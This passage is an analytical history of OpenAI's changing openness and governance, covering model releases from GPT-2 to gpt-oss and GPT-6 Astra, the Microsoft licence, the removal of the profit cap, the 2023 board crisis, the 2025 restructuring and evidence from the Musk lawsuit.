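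The third reason was better. OpenAI reviewed each application before the developer could offer it to the public, and it said it would end access for uses such as harassment, spam and fake grassroots campaigns. In a later comment to the NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, OpenAI (2024) described how it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If OpenAI had published those models, the hackers could have run them on their own machines, where OpenAI could not have detected them.

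### Microsoft's exclusive licence

On 22 September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3. OpenAI's (2020) notice that day did not use the word "exclusive", and stressed that API customers would keep their access. Neither announcement made clear what Microsoft had that others did not. According to the technology site Gizmodo's *Microsoft Lands Exclusive License for OpenAI's Astonishing GPT-3 Model*, a Microsoft spokesperson said the company had "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model", which would let it build the technology directly into its products.

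Elon Musk responded on Twitter two days later: "This does seem like the opposite of open. OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft." CNN (2020) reported that other Twitter users also thought the deal contradicted OpenAI's aim of making its work accessible to all. Etzioni told GeekWire that the company "should be renamed ClosedAI". The Canadian blogger Stephen Downes, who had discussed OpenAI's move towards profit more than a year before, supposed that the licence was inevitable, but wrote in *Microsoft teams up with OpenAI to exclusively license GPT-3 language model* that he disliked seeing projects "misuse the word 'open' to mean 'commercial'".

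Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, disagreed. He told GeekWire that OpenAI was still working to benefit humanity and had to become more commercial to compete with corporate laboratories. "I don't begrudge them that," he said.

Musk's first sentence was fair about the weights and the code, but not about the paper. "Captured" was too strong, because OpenAI could still sell GPT-3 through the API to anyone, including Microsoft's competitors.

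The licence is useful evidence about OpenAI's motives because safety does not explain why it had to be exclusive. Someone worried about misuse could accept giving GPT-3 to one large company, which is easier to supervise than thousands of anonymous users. But OpenAI could have offered the same terms to Amazon, or to universities that agreed to strict security. Ruling this out protected Microsoft's commercial advantage and had no obvious benefit for the public.

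MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020) recalled that many people had speculated in 2019 that OpenAI was holding back GPT-2 partly so that it could license the model later. They were wrong about GPT-2, which OpenAI gave away, but OpenAI did hold back and license its next model, GPT-3.

That December, in Tech Brew's *On OpenAI's 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman*, Brockman traced OpenAI's change of mind about openness to its decision not to publish GPT-2. The team had realised that powerful systems can do both good and harm, and that their developers cannot leave it to the world to decide how to use them. "There's no undo button for open source," he said. He also said that GPT-3, with the API, was OpenAI's first general-purpose system that was "immediately commercially valuable".

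Brockman was right that nobody can recall a published model. That is a reason to be careful before publishing, as OpenAI was with GPT-2, but OpenAI eventually published GPT-2. GPT-3 was more capable, and so potentially more dangerous, and it was also a model people would pay for. Because both things changed at once, GPT-3 alone doesn't show which mattered more in OpenAI's decision to withhold the model.

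### GPT-4 and the missing details

In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, a Vice article called OpenAI "neither transparent nor driven by positive human impact". Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Now Everything It Promised Not To Be* (2023) reposted part of the article, and one commenter there complained that OpenAI now released "next to nothing, and definitely not models and weights".

The commenter was exaggerating. OpenAI had published the weights of CLIP, which matches images to descriptions, and of Whisper, which transcribes speech. It had also published Triton, a programming language for the processors that run AI. But it had not published the weights of any of the large language models it sold.

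Two weeks later, in March 2023, OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4, with many test results and a long discussion of risks. Citing competition and safety, it withheld the model's size and design, the hardware, the training data and the training method. It had still shared such details about GPT-3.

Ilya Sutskever told The Verge, a technology news site, that competition was the more important reason for the time being, and that safety would matter more as models became more powerful. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly in its early years. He argued that if AGI is going to be extremely powerful, it makes no sense to let everyone have it, and he expected this to become obvious to everyone within a few years.

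Sutskever had co-written the 2015 launch statement that encouraged publishing, so he was openly reversing his position. His ranking is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2017 promise not to keep information private for private benefit.

### Safety or commerce?

Concern for safety and desire for profit would both lead a company to keep the weights of its best model private. To tell the two motives apart, one has to look at cases where they would lead to different decisions.

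Training details are one such case. Knowing how many parameters GPT-4 has would not help anyone write spam or break into a computer, but it would help a competitor plan its own model, so commercial motives explain this secrecy better than concern about misuse does. Safety could still be a reason, because someone who thinks a race to AGI is dangerous may want to avoid helping competitors. OpenAI may also have had a legal motive for saying little about its data, since authors and newspapers have sued it for training models on their work.

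If danger were the only reason to withhold a model, OpenAI could publish it once other developers had released equally capable ones, because keeping it secret would no longer protect anybody. By August 2025 people could download models far better than GPT-3, yet OpenAI had still not published GPT-3's weights. This is evidence that safety was not the only reason. It is only weak evidence of a commercial motive, though, because few customers would have paid for such an old model by then. OpenAI may have seen nothing to gain by publishing it.

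The best evidence that OpenAI acted for the sake of safety would be a decision that cost it money. In 2020 it turned some customers away from the API, and it started with a small trial despite having tens of thousands of applicants. But a company may also do these things to protect its reputation, or because it doesn't have enough computers.

On this evidence, commercial motives explain the exclusive licence and OpenAI's decision not to disclose how it trained GPT-4 better than safety does. Safety was a real reason for selling controlled access to GPT-3 instead of publishing it, but OpenAI listed income first among its reasons.

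### Open weights again

In spring 2025 OpenAI said it would publish the weights of a language model again. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, explained that startups and developers wanted models they could adapt to special tasks and run on their own computers, with full control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025). He did not describe a change in OpenAI's view of the risks.

OpenAI published two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025, five years and nine months after releasing the full GPT-2. Anyone could download, change and sell them under a standard free licence. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that the larger model nearly matched o4-mini, one of the company's paid models, on tests of reasoning, and could run on a single high-end processor.

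OpenAI first tried to find out how much harm an attacker could do with the larger model. It trained versions on biology and cybersecurity data so that they would no longer refuse dangerous requests, and then tested them. Even these versions did not reach OpenAI's threshold for "high" capability in either field. Three outside groups of experts reviewed the method. The test was more demanding than any OpenAI had done with GPT-2, and it showed that OpenAI could check a model for danger and still publish it.

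Brockman admitted to reporters that "it's been a long time" since OpenAI had released an open model, and called the new ones "complementary to the other products" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI kept its flagship models closed. Safety and commercial interest could again both explain the decision, since the models that were safe enough to give away were also not the ones OpenAI most needed to sell.

The table shows what OpenAI published about four of its language models.

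| Model | Paper or report | Code to run it | Weights | Training details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Yes | Yes | Yes, after nine months | Design and a description of the data |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Yes | No, licensed to Microsoft | No | Size, design and main data sources |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Yes | No | No | Almost none |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Detailed design, but little about the data |

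OpenAI described the training data for gpt-oss only as mostly English text with an emphasis on science, programming and general knowledge. This is why people call such models "open-weight" rather than open-source. The developer of an open-source model also provides the complete source code, training data and methods, according to Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months*. OpenAI was not unusual in withholding details of its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases from across the industry and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

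Mozilla's survey also partly supports Zhang's fear that the field would close. The leading companies had mostly closed their best models, but enough others published theirs that the public was never far behind. In a ranking of models from 1 September 2026, the top four were closed and the next four were open, and Mozilla estimated that open models were about four months behind on long tasks.

### What OpenAI shares and withholds in late 2026

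OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, first to selected business customers and then more widely through the API and ChatGPT subscriptions. *OpenAI发布新款模型GPT-6 Astra* (Wu, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, listed the figures a customer needs, such as prices and how much text the model can handle at once. None of the releases OpenAI listed on its research page from July to early November was an open-weight model.

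The safety case for keeping Astra's weights private is much stronger than it was for GPT-3. In 2020 OpenAI worried mainly about spam, harassment and disinformation. Astra, given the right tools, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* puts it in the "Critical" category for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. Sutskever predicted that safety would become a more important reason for secrecy, and in cybersecurity, at least, it has, though the commercial reason remains.

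OpenAI has meanwhile published a great deal of mathematics. On 1 August it shared ten results, with explanations of the model's reasoning, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026). On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, by a model it had not released. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* was generous in some ways. OpenAI provided computer-checkable versions of many proofs, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and estimates of the computing used, which averaged about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking per result. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release* that OpenAI also promised to correct mistakes and keep every earlier version of the papers public.

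Mathematicians objected to the closed model. A week earlier, an independent advisory group that OpenAI helped assemble had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private systems. The group warned of "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". OpenAI followed some of the group's advice on publication but rejected this request. The company said it had to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and science to develop better tools for those fields, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

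A closed model does less damage to mathematics than to most research on AI. If OpenAI publishes a proof, a mathematician can check every step without knowing anything about the system that wrote it. With GPT-3, outsiders could read about the results but could examine the model only through an interface that OpenAI controlled. The mathematicians complained about who gets to make the next discovery, because OpenAI could use its proof-writing model on thousands of open problems while everyone else had to wait for the papers.

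OpenAI said it was working to release the model responsibly. Its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* states that training began only on 28 August, so by 6 October the public had waited less than six weeks, much less than the nine months OpenAI took to publish all of GPT-2. But OpenAI ended that wait in 2019 by giving away the weights. Since then, when it has released its leading language models, it has let people use them only on its own terms.

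## What became of the cap and of nonprofit control, 2021 to 2026

Once OpenAI was earning money from GPT-3 and later products, the size of the cap became a practical question. Critics had warned in 2019 that OpenAI could change the cap and that the nonprofit would give in to investors. Alex Irpan had imagined the limit rising from 100 times an investment to 1,000 times.

### How the cap changed

At first the cap seems to have fallen, as OpenAI had predicted in March 2019. In 2021 Altman said the cap was "single digits now", apparently meaning the cap for new investors. A 2022 press report put it at about 20 times their investment for some venture capital investors. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI negotiated with each investor separately, and it rarely disclosed the results.

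In *Corporate Structure for AI Companies*, an April 2023 interview for Stanford University, Ilya Sutskever compared a stake in OpenAI to a bond, because "once it's paid out, it's gone". An ordinary company owes its shareholders a share of its profits for as long as it exists, but OpenAI had a "finite obligation". People who joined early had higher caps, and the caps fell as the company succeeded. Once OpenAI had paid everyone what it owed, it would become a nonprofit again. Sutskever thought this could happen around the time AI began to cause great economic disruption.

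The Economist reported in the same year that OpenAI had changed the rules so that the 100x cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI does not appear to have discussed this change publicly. Starting from 100x in 2025, the cap would have reached about 250x in 2030 and 620x in 2035, and passed Irpan's 1,000x in 2038. The change would also have undermined Sutskever's comparison with a bond, because a bond pays a fixed sum, while the most that OpenAI could owe would have grown every year. An investor below the cap in 2025 whose returns then grew by less than 20% a year would never have reached it.

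The rule had little time to matter before OpenAI removed the caps on 28 October 2025. Everyone with a stake in the company, including the nonprofit, now holds what OpenAI calls "the same type of traditional stock", so investors' returns no longer have a limit. In 2019 OpenAI had kept the right to change its structure, so it did not break a written promise, but the people who warned that the cap could be removed were right.

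### Was the cap about to take effect?

An outside estimate puts OpenAI's valuation at $3 billion or less when it took its first investors in 2019. The company did not publish a figure at the time. By the spring of 2025, investors valued it at $300 billion.

Suppose someone invested $10 million at the $3 billion valuation and received a third of 1% of the company. At $300 billion, that share would be worth $1 billion, or 100 times the investment. But OpenAI had sold many new stakes since 2019, which shrank the shares of existing holders. If the early investor's share had shrunk to 60% of its original size, it would be worth $600 million, or 60 times the investment.

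The table applies the same assumptions to later valuations. The October 2025 valuation follows from the nonprofit's new 26% stake, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. The June 2026 valuation comes from CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

| Date | Value of the company | Early stake if its share had not shrunk | Early stake at 60% of its first share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | $300 billion | 100x | 60x |
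| October 2025 | $500 billion | 167x | 100x |
| June 2026 | $852 billion | 284x | 170x |

On these assumptions, the early investor's return reached 100x in the month that OpenAI removed the cap. The exact match is a coincidence of using round numbers, and a different guess about the 2019 valuation or the later sales would change the date. But under any plausible guess, the first investors were near the limit by 2025.

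These investors were near the cap only on paper, however, and were probably many years from reaching it in cash. The cap limited the money they received, and OpenAI was still spending more than it earned. An investor whose share had shrunk to 0.2% would have collected $1 billion only after the company had paid out $500 billion. OpenAI's revenue was then a little over $13 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*.

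But investors had reason to care about the cap much sooner. Nobody would pay more than $1 billion for a stake that could never return more than $1 billion, so the cap would have stopped the stake from gaining value as its paper value neared that limit. This matters to anyone who hopes to sell, and OpenAI was moving towards a stock market listing.

Advisor Perspectives (2025) expected early investors such as Khosla Ventures, Infosys and Peter Thiel to gain most from the end of the cap. It thought Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, was less likely to earn 100 times the $30 billion he was investing, which would be $3 trillion. But the 100x cap applied to the first round, and Son's may well have been much lower.

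For the same reason, later investors' lower caps may have been as close to taking effect as the 100x cap on the first investors. By October 2025 Microsoft's stake was worth $135 billion, a little over ten times the $13 billion it had invested. In 2019 OpenAI had declined to disclose Microsoft's cap. If any of Microsoft's later money came with a single-digit cap, that part of its stake could already have reached the limit on paper.

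### Why OpenAI dropped it

In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it would replace the capped-profit structure with ordinary stock (OpenAI, 2025). In a letter to employees, Altman wrote that the old structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world of "many great AGI companies".

This argument has some merit. If one company might end up with a large part of the world's income, the public has a strong interest in limiting what its owners can take, and the danger is smaller when several companies compete. Competition also made it harder for OpenAI to raise money under a cap, because investors could choose rivals that had none. *The Windfall Clause* had raised the same concern.

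But if competition was going to keep OpenAI's profits modest, investors' returns would never have reached the caps, and they would have lost nothing by keeping them. They wanted the caps removed, which suggests that at least some of them expected very large profits.

OpenAI also had a simpler explanation, that investors disliked complicated terms. Its lawyers told California's attorney general in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the structure did not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". But Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that a 100x cap did not really constrain OpenAI's ability to raise money.

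OpenAI's lawyers wrote in the same letter that its recent investments were "conditioned on near-term structure changes". SoftBank had agreed to invest $40 billion, but about $20 billion of that depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring and lifting the cap. Altman's argument about competition may have been sincere, but OpenAI also had a large financial incentive to make the change.

The nonprofit gave up its right to all returns above the caps in exchange for 26% of the company and a warrant (a right to more shares) that will be worth something if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

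An example with invented numbers shows what the nonprofit gained and lost. Suppose the caps totaled $1 trillion. Under the old terms, investors and employees would have received the first $1 trillion the company paid out, and the nonprofit everything after that. Under the new terms, the nonprofit receives 26 cents of every dollar from the start. If the company pays out $500 billion, the nonprofit gets $130 billion instead of nothing. If it pays out $10 trillion, the nonprofit gets $2.6 trillion, plus whatever the warrant brings, instead of $9 trillion. Not counting the warrant, the nonprofit gets the same amount under either arrangement if the company pays out about $1.35 trillion.

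This slightly understates the old terms. OpenAI's lawyers disclosed that the nonprofit had also received a capped stake in 2019, in return for the assets it moved into the company, so it would have had some income before the other caps took effect.

The new terms fix a problem TechCrunch identified in 2019, that OpenAI's investors could become very rich from ordinary products while the nonprofit received little. But they give up most of what Greg Brockman had promised if OpenAI built AGI and earned trillions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history. He thought control of the company was worth a stake of 20% to 40%, before counting the lost profits above the caps.

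By 2025 the two sides had swapped arguments. Critics had called the cap meaningless in 2019, but now OpenAI played it down and its critics argued that AGI would have made the nonprofit's share enormous. Mowshowitz takes AGI seriously and was never likely to share TechCrunch's view that it was nowhere near. But OpenAI did change its position, and only when the cap had begun to cost its investors something.

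### The charge of hype

OpenAI's income is also relevant to the older complaint that its talk of AGI was hype. In 2019, for example, Vice doubted that OpenAI's technology would earn enough to reward its investors.

That doubt now looks mistaken. *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* puts OpenAI's revenue at more than $13 billion a year by the time of the restructuring. Its valuation of $852 billion in June 2026 was more than 280 times the outside estimate for 2019. But OpenAI still has to show that it can make a profit. A projection from the time of the restructuring had it spending $115 billion more than it took in through 2029.

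What OpenAI's models can do is better evidence about AGI than its revenue, because a company can sell a great deal of software without being anywhere near AGI. By 2026 OpenAI had a model that could settle hundreds of open research problems in mathematics. In September of that year Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI systems from human feedback, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that there was a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He said his forecast was extremely uncertain, and that it could be anywhere from several months to several years before AI does all the work of AI researchers.

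The critics who said that talk of AGI was only a way of attracting money were mostly wrong. They had a better case against OpenAI's tone, because in July 2019 the company treated it as certain that AGI would be worth many times the cap, which nobody could have known then.

### November 2023: the board uses its power

In 2019 the defenders of the new structure put most of their trust in the nonprofit's board. In November 2023 the board removed Altman as chief executive and removed both him and Brockman as directors, but Altman returned to the company within days.

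The board's dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive showed that it had the legal power to act without any investor's permission. Even Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion, had no vote. The dismissal was evidence against the criticism that the nonprofit's control was a fiction.

The board had much less power in practice. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. The directors could legally have refused to take Altman back, but they would then have controlled a company with hardly any staff. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him soon left the board.

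Employees held stakes in the company too, and in 2025 a group of nonprofits and labour leaders claimed that the employees had backed Altman to protect their own money. OpenAI's lawyers called this an "outrageous claim" with "zero support", and said that the employees were dedicated to the mission. Outsiders cannot tell which side is right, because loyalty and money were both reasons to want Altman back. Whatever the employees' motives, the episode exposed a weakness, because a board that cannot act without the consent of people who hold stakes in the company does not fully control it.

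One reported exchange suggests that some managers had also lost sight of the board's purpose. Shortly after the dismissal, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, reportedly told Helen Toner that she had violated her duties by voting for it. As a director of a charity, Toner owed her duty to its mission and to humanity, not to the company's shareholders.

OpenAI told the attorney general that the nonprofit had "emerged stronger than ever". In the following months it added five independent directors, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and opened a whistleblower hotline. Microsoft received a nonvoting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024. Public Citizen, an American consumer rights group, took the opposite view of these events in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, arguing that it had been clear since at least November 2023 that OpenAI as a whole was functioning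 as a for-profit corporation.

Better policies and more directors are real improvements, but they give the next board no guidance on what to do if the staff threaten to leave. Public Citizen did not mention that an ordinary company's directors would have found it much harder to justify dismissing a chief executive whose business was growing so fast.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

Thirteen months later, on 27 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) proposed to give up the arrangement and turn the company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. Hays (2024) reported in *OpenAI confirms plans to become a for-profit company* that the nonprofit would continue to exist but would no longer be in control. Under the plan, the for-profit side "will run and control OpenAI's operations and business" (quoted in The News International).

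OpenAI's stated reason was that investors wanted to back the company but, at that scale of capital, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It had just raised $6.6 billion, which Hays called the largest venture capital round in history, and wanted to raise more.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the plan. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024), he feared that a well-funded, separate nonprofit would give the business too much freedom to become a "normal company". Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring by former employees, legal scholars and civic groups, later pointed out that this nonprofit would have had no explicit connection to AI safety or security.

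This was the outcome that critics had feared in March 2019. OpenAI needed money, investors objected to the nonprofit's control, and OpenAI offered to remove it. The plan came from the nonprofit's own board. Its directors could argue that the mission needed the money, and that a wealthy nonprofit might do more good than one with a difficult company to supervise. But they were proposing to give away the power meant to protect the mission from this kind of pressure.

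On 5 May 2025 OpenAI changed course and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, wrote that the directors had decided this after "hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, was blunter, saying in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that OpenAI had changed the plan after "engagement and prompting" from her and her Californian colleague, Rob Bonta.

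Her account is more convincing. Jennings had been reviewing the restructuring since October 2024, and either state could have sued to stop it. The nonprofit kept control largely because public officials insisted on it.

### Does the nonprofit still control OpenAI?

The restructuring closed in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the new public benefit corporation, Microsoft about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The foundation's control does not depend on the size of its stake. It comes from a special class of shares and from conditions that OpenAI accepted in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and in its talks with Delaware:

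- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell itself, or to create most kinds of new shares that carry a vote on directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore the financial interests of shareholders.
- The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk limits.
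- The foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to weaken its rights over the company or change the company's mission.

OpenAI and its defenders can fairly say that nonprofit control survived. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, called the result the strongest "mission-focused governance in the industry today". In 2019 the public had only OpenAI's own description of its safeguards, but some are now in a signed agreement, and the state can take disputes about them to court in San Francisco. Even Page Hedley, a former employee who helped organise the campaign against the restructuring, saw the rule about safety decisions and the committee's power to stop a release as silver linings.

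The other reading is that the nonprofit kept control only on paper. Robert Weissman, the co-president of Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the company. The board did try in November 2023, but its failure supports his case more than it weakens it. Critics of the agreement with California complained that it had many gaps, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

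The most obvious weakness is that the two boards have nearly the same members. When the restructuring closed, every director of the foundation also sat on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. The foundation can overrule the company's directors if they approve something that harms the mission, but its directors would mostly be overruling themselves. The Delaware Department of Justice required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the foundation's board. OpenAI still described this as a future step when it updated its account of its structure after Christiano joined in September 2026.

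The safety rule is also narrower than the one it replaced. In 2019 investors agreed that the company's duty to its mission came before any duty to make a profit, whatever the subject. Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance its public purpose against the interests of shareholders and of other people it affects. OpenAI's directors may ignore shareholders' interests on safety and security, but not when they set prices, choose products or decide who can use a model. The foundation's directors can also give up its special shares, and in December 2024 the nonprofit's board was ready to give up control.

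The nonprofit's legal control survived, and on safety it is now more detailed and easier to enforce than in 2019. There is much less reason to believe that the foundation would use that control against the wishes of staff and investors, though one new director, Christiano, might. He joined the board to work on safety oversight, wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and said that his joining was not an endorsement. He asked the public to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

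A stock market listing will put the arrangement under more strain. OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June 2026. Later that month Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In September Altman confirmed that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, but gave a different reason. He told Fortune that a listing would be "ill-advised" given "everything happening with safety" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said OpenAI had put up with its "incredibly complicated structure" for moments like this one, when it had to make decisions that were not obviously good for its shareholders.

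He gave the same explanation that OpenAI gave in 2019 for the nonprofit's control, and he may have meant it. But a company that wants a higher price also has a reason to wait, and Ma noted that markets were unsettled and that shares in Musk's SpaceX had tumbled after an early jump. The delay is therefore weak evidence of who is in charge. If OpenAI lists under the present terms, new shareholders will be able to sell their shares whenever they like, but only the foundation will be able to replace the directors.

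## What the court record showed about the founders' intentions, 2024 to 2026

Some critics in 2019, such as Ben Recht, went beyond warnings about investors and doubted that the founders had ever been sincere. Nobody outside OpenAI could test that claim, because it was about what the founders privately wanted.

In August 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court. On 13 December 2024 OpenAI (2024) responded by publishing emails and messages that the founders had exchanged since 2015. Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private diary and quoted from it. Both sides chose what to make public, and both sometimes cut quotations short in ways that helped their case.

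### When the founders began to want a company

On 20 November 2015, three weeks before OpenAI's launch, Altman sent Musk a plan for a nonprofit whose board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp", an ordinary American company, "with a parallel nonprofit". His reason was that combining a nonprofit salary with stock from Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman then ran, would muddle people's incentives. OpenAI cites the reply as evidence that Musk questioned the nonprofit form from the start, but the reason he gave was narrower than that.

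The founders chose a nonprofit anyway, and none of the emails that OpenAI published shows them planning a company before 2017. This counts against Recht's view. If they had wanted a company in 2015, they could have taken Musk's suggestion.

By the summer of 2017 they had changed their minds. On 12 July Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that OpenAI would have to spend exponentially more on hardware every year, and that AGI could probably be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. The next day Brockman told Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, about a meeting with Musk. Musk had said that a nonprofit was the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now", and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On 21 July Brockman sent Musk a plan with three stages: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company for AI research and hardware from 2018, and later a government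 project.

OpenAI's leaders therefore wanted a for-profit company about 20 months before they announced one. In March 2019, Jack Clark said that OpenAI had been discussing the change for more than a year, which was true but understated how long the idea had existed.

The emails support Sutskever's public explanation that OpenAI needed the money for computing, because he had made the same argument privately in 2017, when he had no critics to answer. Donations had also fallen far short of the $1 billion the founders had announced. According to Brockman's notes from November 2017, Musk complained that he had provided 70% of the cash. Musk gave about $38 million in all, so OpenAI had collected at most about $54 million by then, or roughly 5% of the announced sum.

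But the founders were preparing for costs they expected later, not for an immediate shortage of money. In the same notes, Brockman put OpenAI's needs for 2018 at $150 million at most and wrote that more money would not make it move faster. On 17 December 2018, less than three months before OpenAI LP was announced, Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough for about two years "even with aggressive growth".

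The emails fit less well with the 2015 launch statement, in which Brockman and Sutskever encouraged researchers to publish. On 31 January 2018 Brockman told Musk, "We don't encourage paper writing". He was explaining why a count of accepted papers was a poor measure of OpenAI's work, not admitting to secrecy, but the enthusiasm for publishing had clearly faded since 2015.

In the same email, Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool". To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI must try its best to remain a nonprofit and put more effort into safety, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". The word "tool" could suggest that the ideals were for show. The rest reads like real concern, although Brockman was writing to a major donor who worried about AI and whose support he wanted to keep.

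### The negotiations of September 2017

Musk and the others agreed that they needed a company but not on who would control it. On 4 September Zilis told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50% and 60% of it. Musk also wanted to be chief executive. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

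OpenAI quotes an email in which Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". Its summary leaves out the end of his sentence, "but this will change quickly". Musk went on to describe a board that might grow to 16 people, on which he would have a quarter of the influence.

On 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want such control, but they feared he would keep it "despite current intent to the contrary".

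Brockman and Sutskever thought Musk's good intentions were a poor safeguard if the structure let him change his mind. This is a good argument, and critics of OpenAI LP later made much the same one against OpenAI, which in 2019 asked the public to accept a structure that its own directors could change.

In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They said they had not pressed Musk about control because they thought their equity was good enough. They called this attitude wrong and offered to give up their equity and personal control to keep working with Musk. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

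The prospect of personal gain from equity had led the founders to neglect the question of who would control AGI, but their concern for the mission made them return to it.

Musk replied nine minutes later. He told them to start something on their own or continue as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was "just being a fool" paying for their startup. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

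### Brockman's diary

Musk's lawyers relied heavily on Brockman's entry for 6 November 2017. They quoted parts of it in a January 2026 court filing, and OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) quoted longer extracts in response.

According to OpenAI, Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats and promising not to recruit its staff or leave for some time. They had not accepted. After a breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote, "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp", by which the founders meant a public benefit corporation. Later in the entry, he ranked a b-corp with a suitable control structure first, a well-funded nonprofit second and leaving to do their own thing third.

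This is strong evidence that Brockman preferred a company. It is weaker evidence of the secret plan that Musk's lawyers described, since Musk had been negotiating with the same people to create a b-corp two months earlier. Sutskever's preference for a company was mild, and according to the notes he said he could "be made happy in the non-profit world".

Two other passages are more damaging. In one, Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". In the other, he expected a nasty fight if they created a for-profit company, and thought Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit without him.

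OpenAI says Brockman was worried about making a false promise and avoided it by refusing Musk's terms, which fits the first passage well. OpenAI also says Musk knew about the preference for a b-corp. This is harder to reconcile with the second passage, in which Brockman thought the accusation would be correct. But he was imagining a future quarrel, and Musk left the board in February 2018, before OpenAI created a company without him.

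In the best-known line, Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from" Musk and convert it without him, and that doing so would be "pretty morally bankrupt". He was writing about what he owed Musk, though people often read the line as a confession about abandoning the mission. His testimony in early May 2026 supports this reading. Lopatto (2026), reporting on the trial, wrote that Brockman and Sutskever had considered removing Musk from the board but decided against it because it felt wrong personally, even though it felt right for the mission.

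Another entry shows that Brockman was also thinking about his own wealth. 3DTested's *OpenAI cofounder's notes seemingly point to plan with Altman to oust Musk* (2026) reports that he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy both "the economics" and their ability to choose a leader. OpenAI left this entry out of its January post.

OpenAI said it rejected Musk's terms because they were contrary to the mission. The entry shows that Brockman also had a financial reason to reject them, and the refusal alone cannot show which reason mattered more. His concern for the mission may still have been sincere. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports his trial testimony that no one person should have "full and absolute control over OpenAI". He and Sutskever had told Musk the same thing in 2017.

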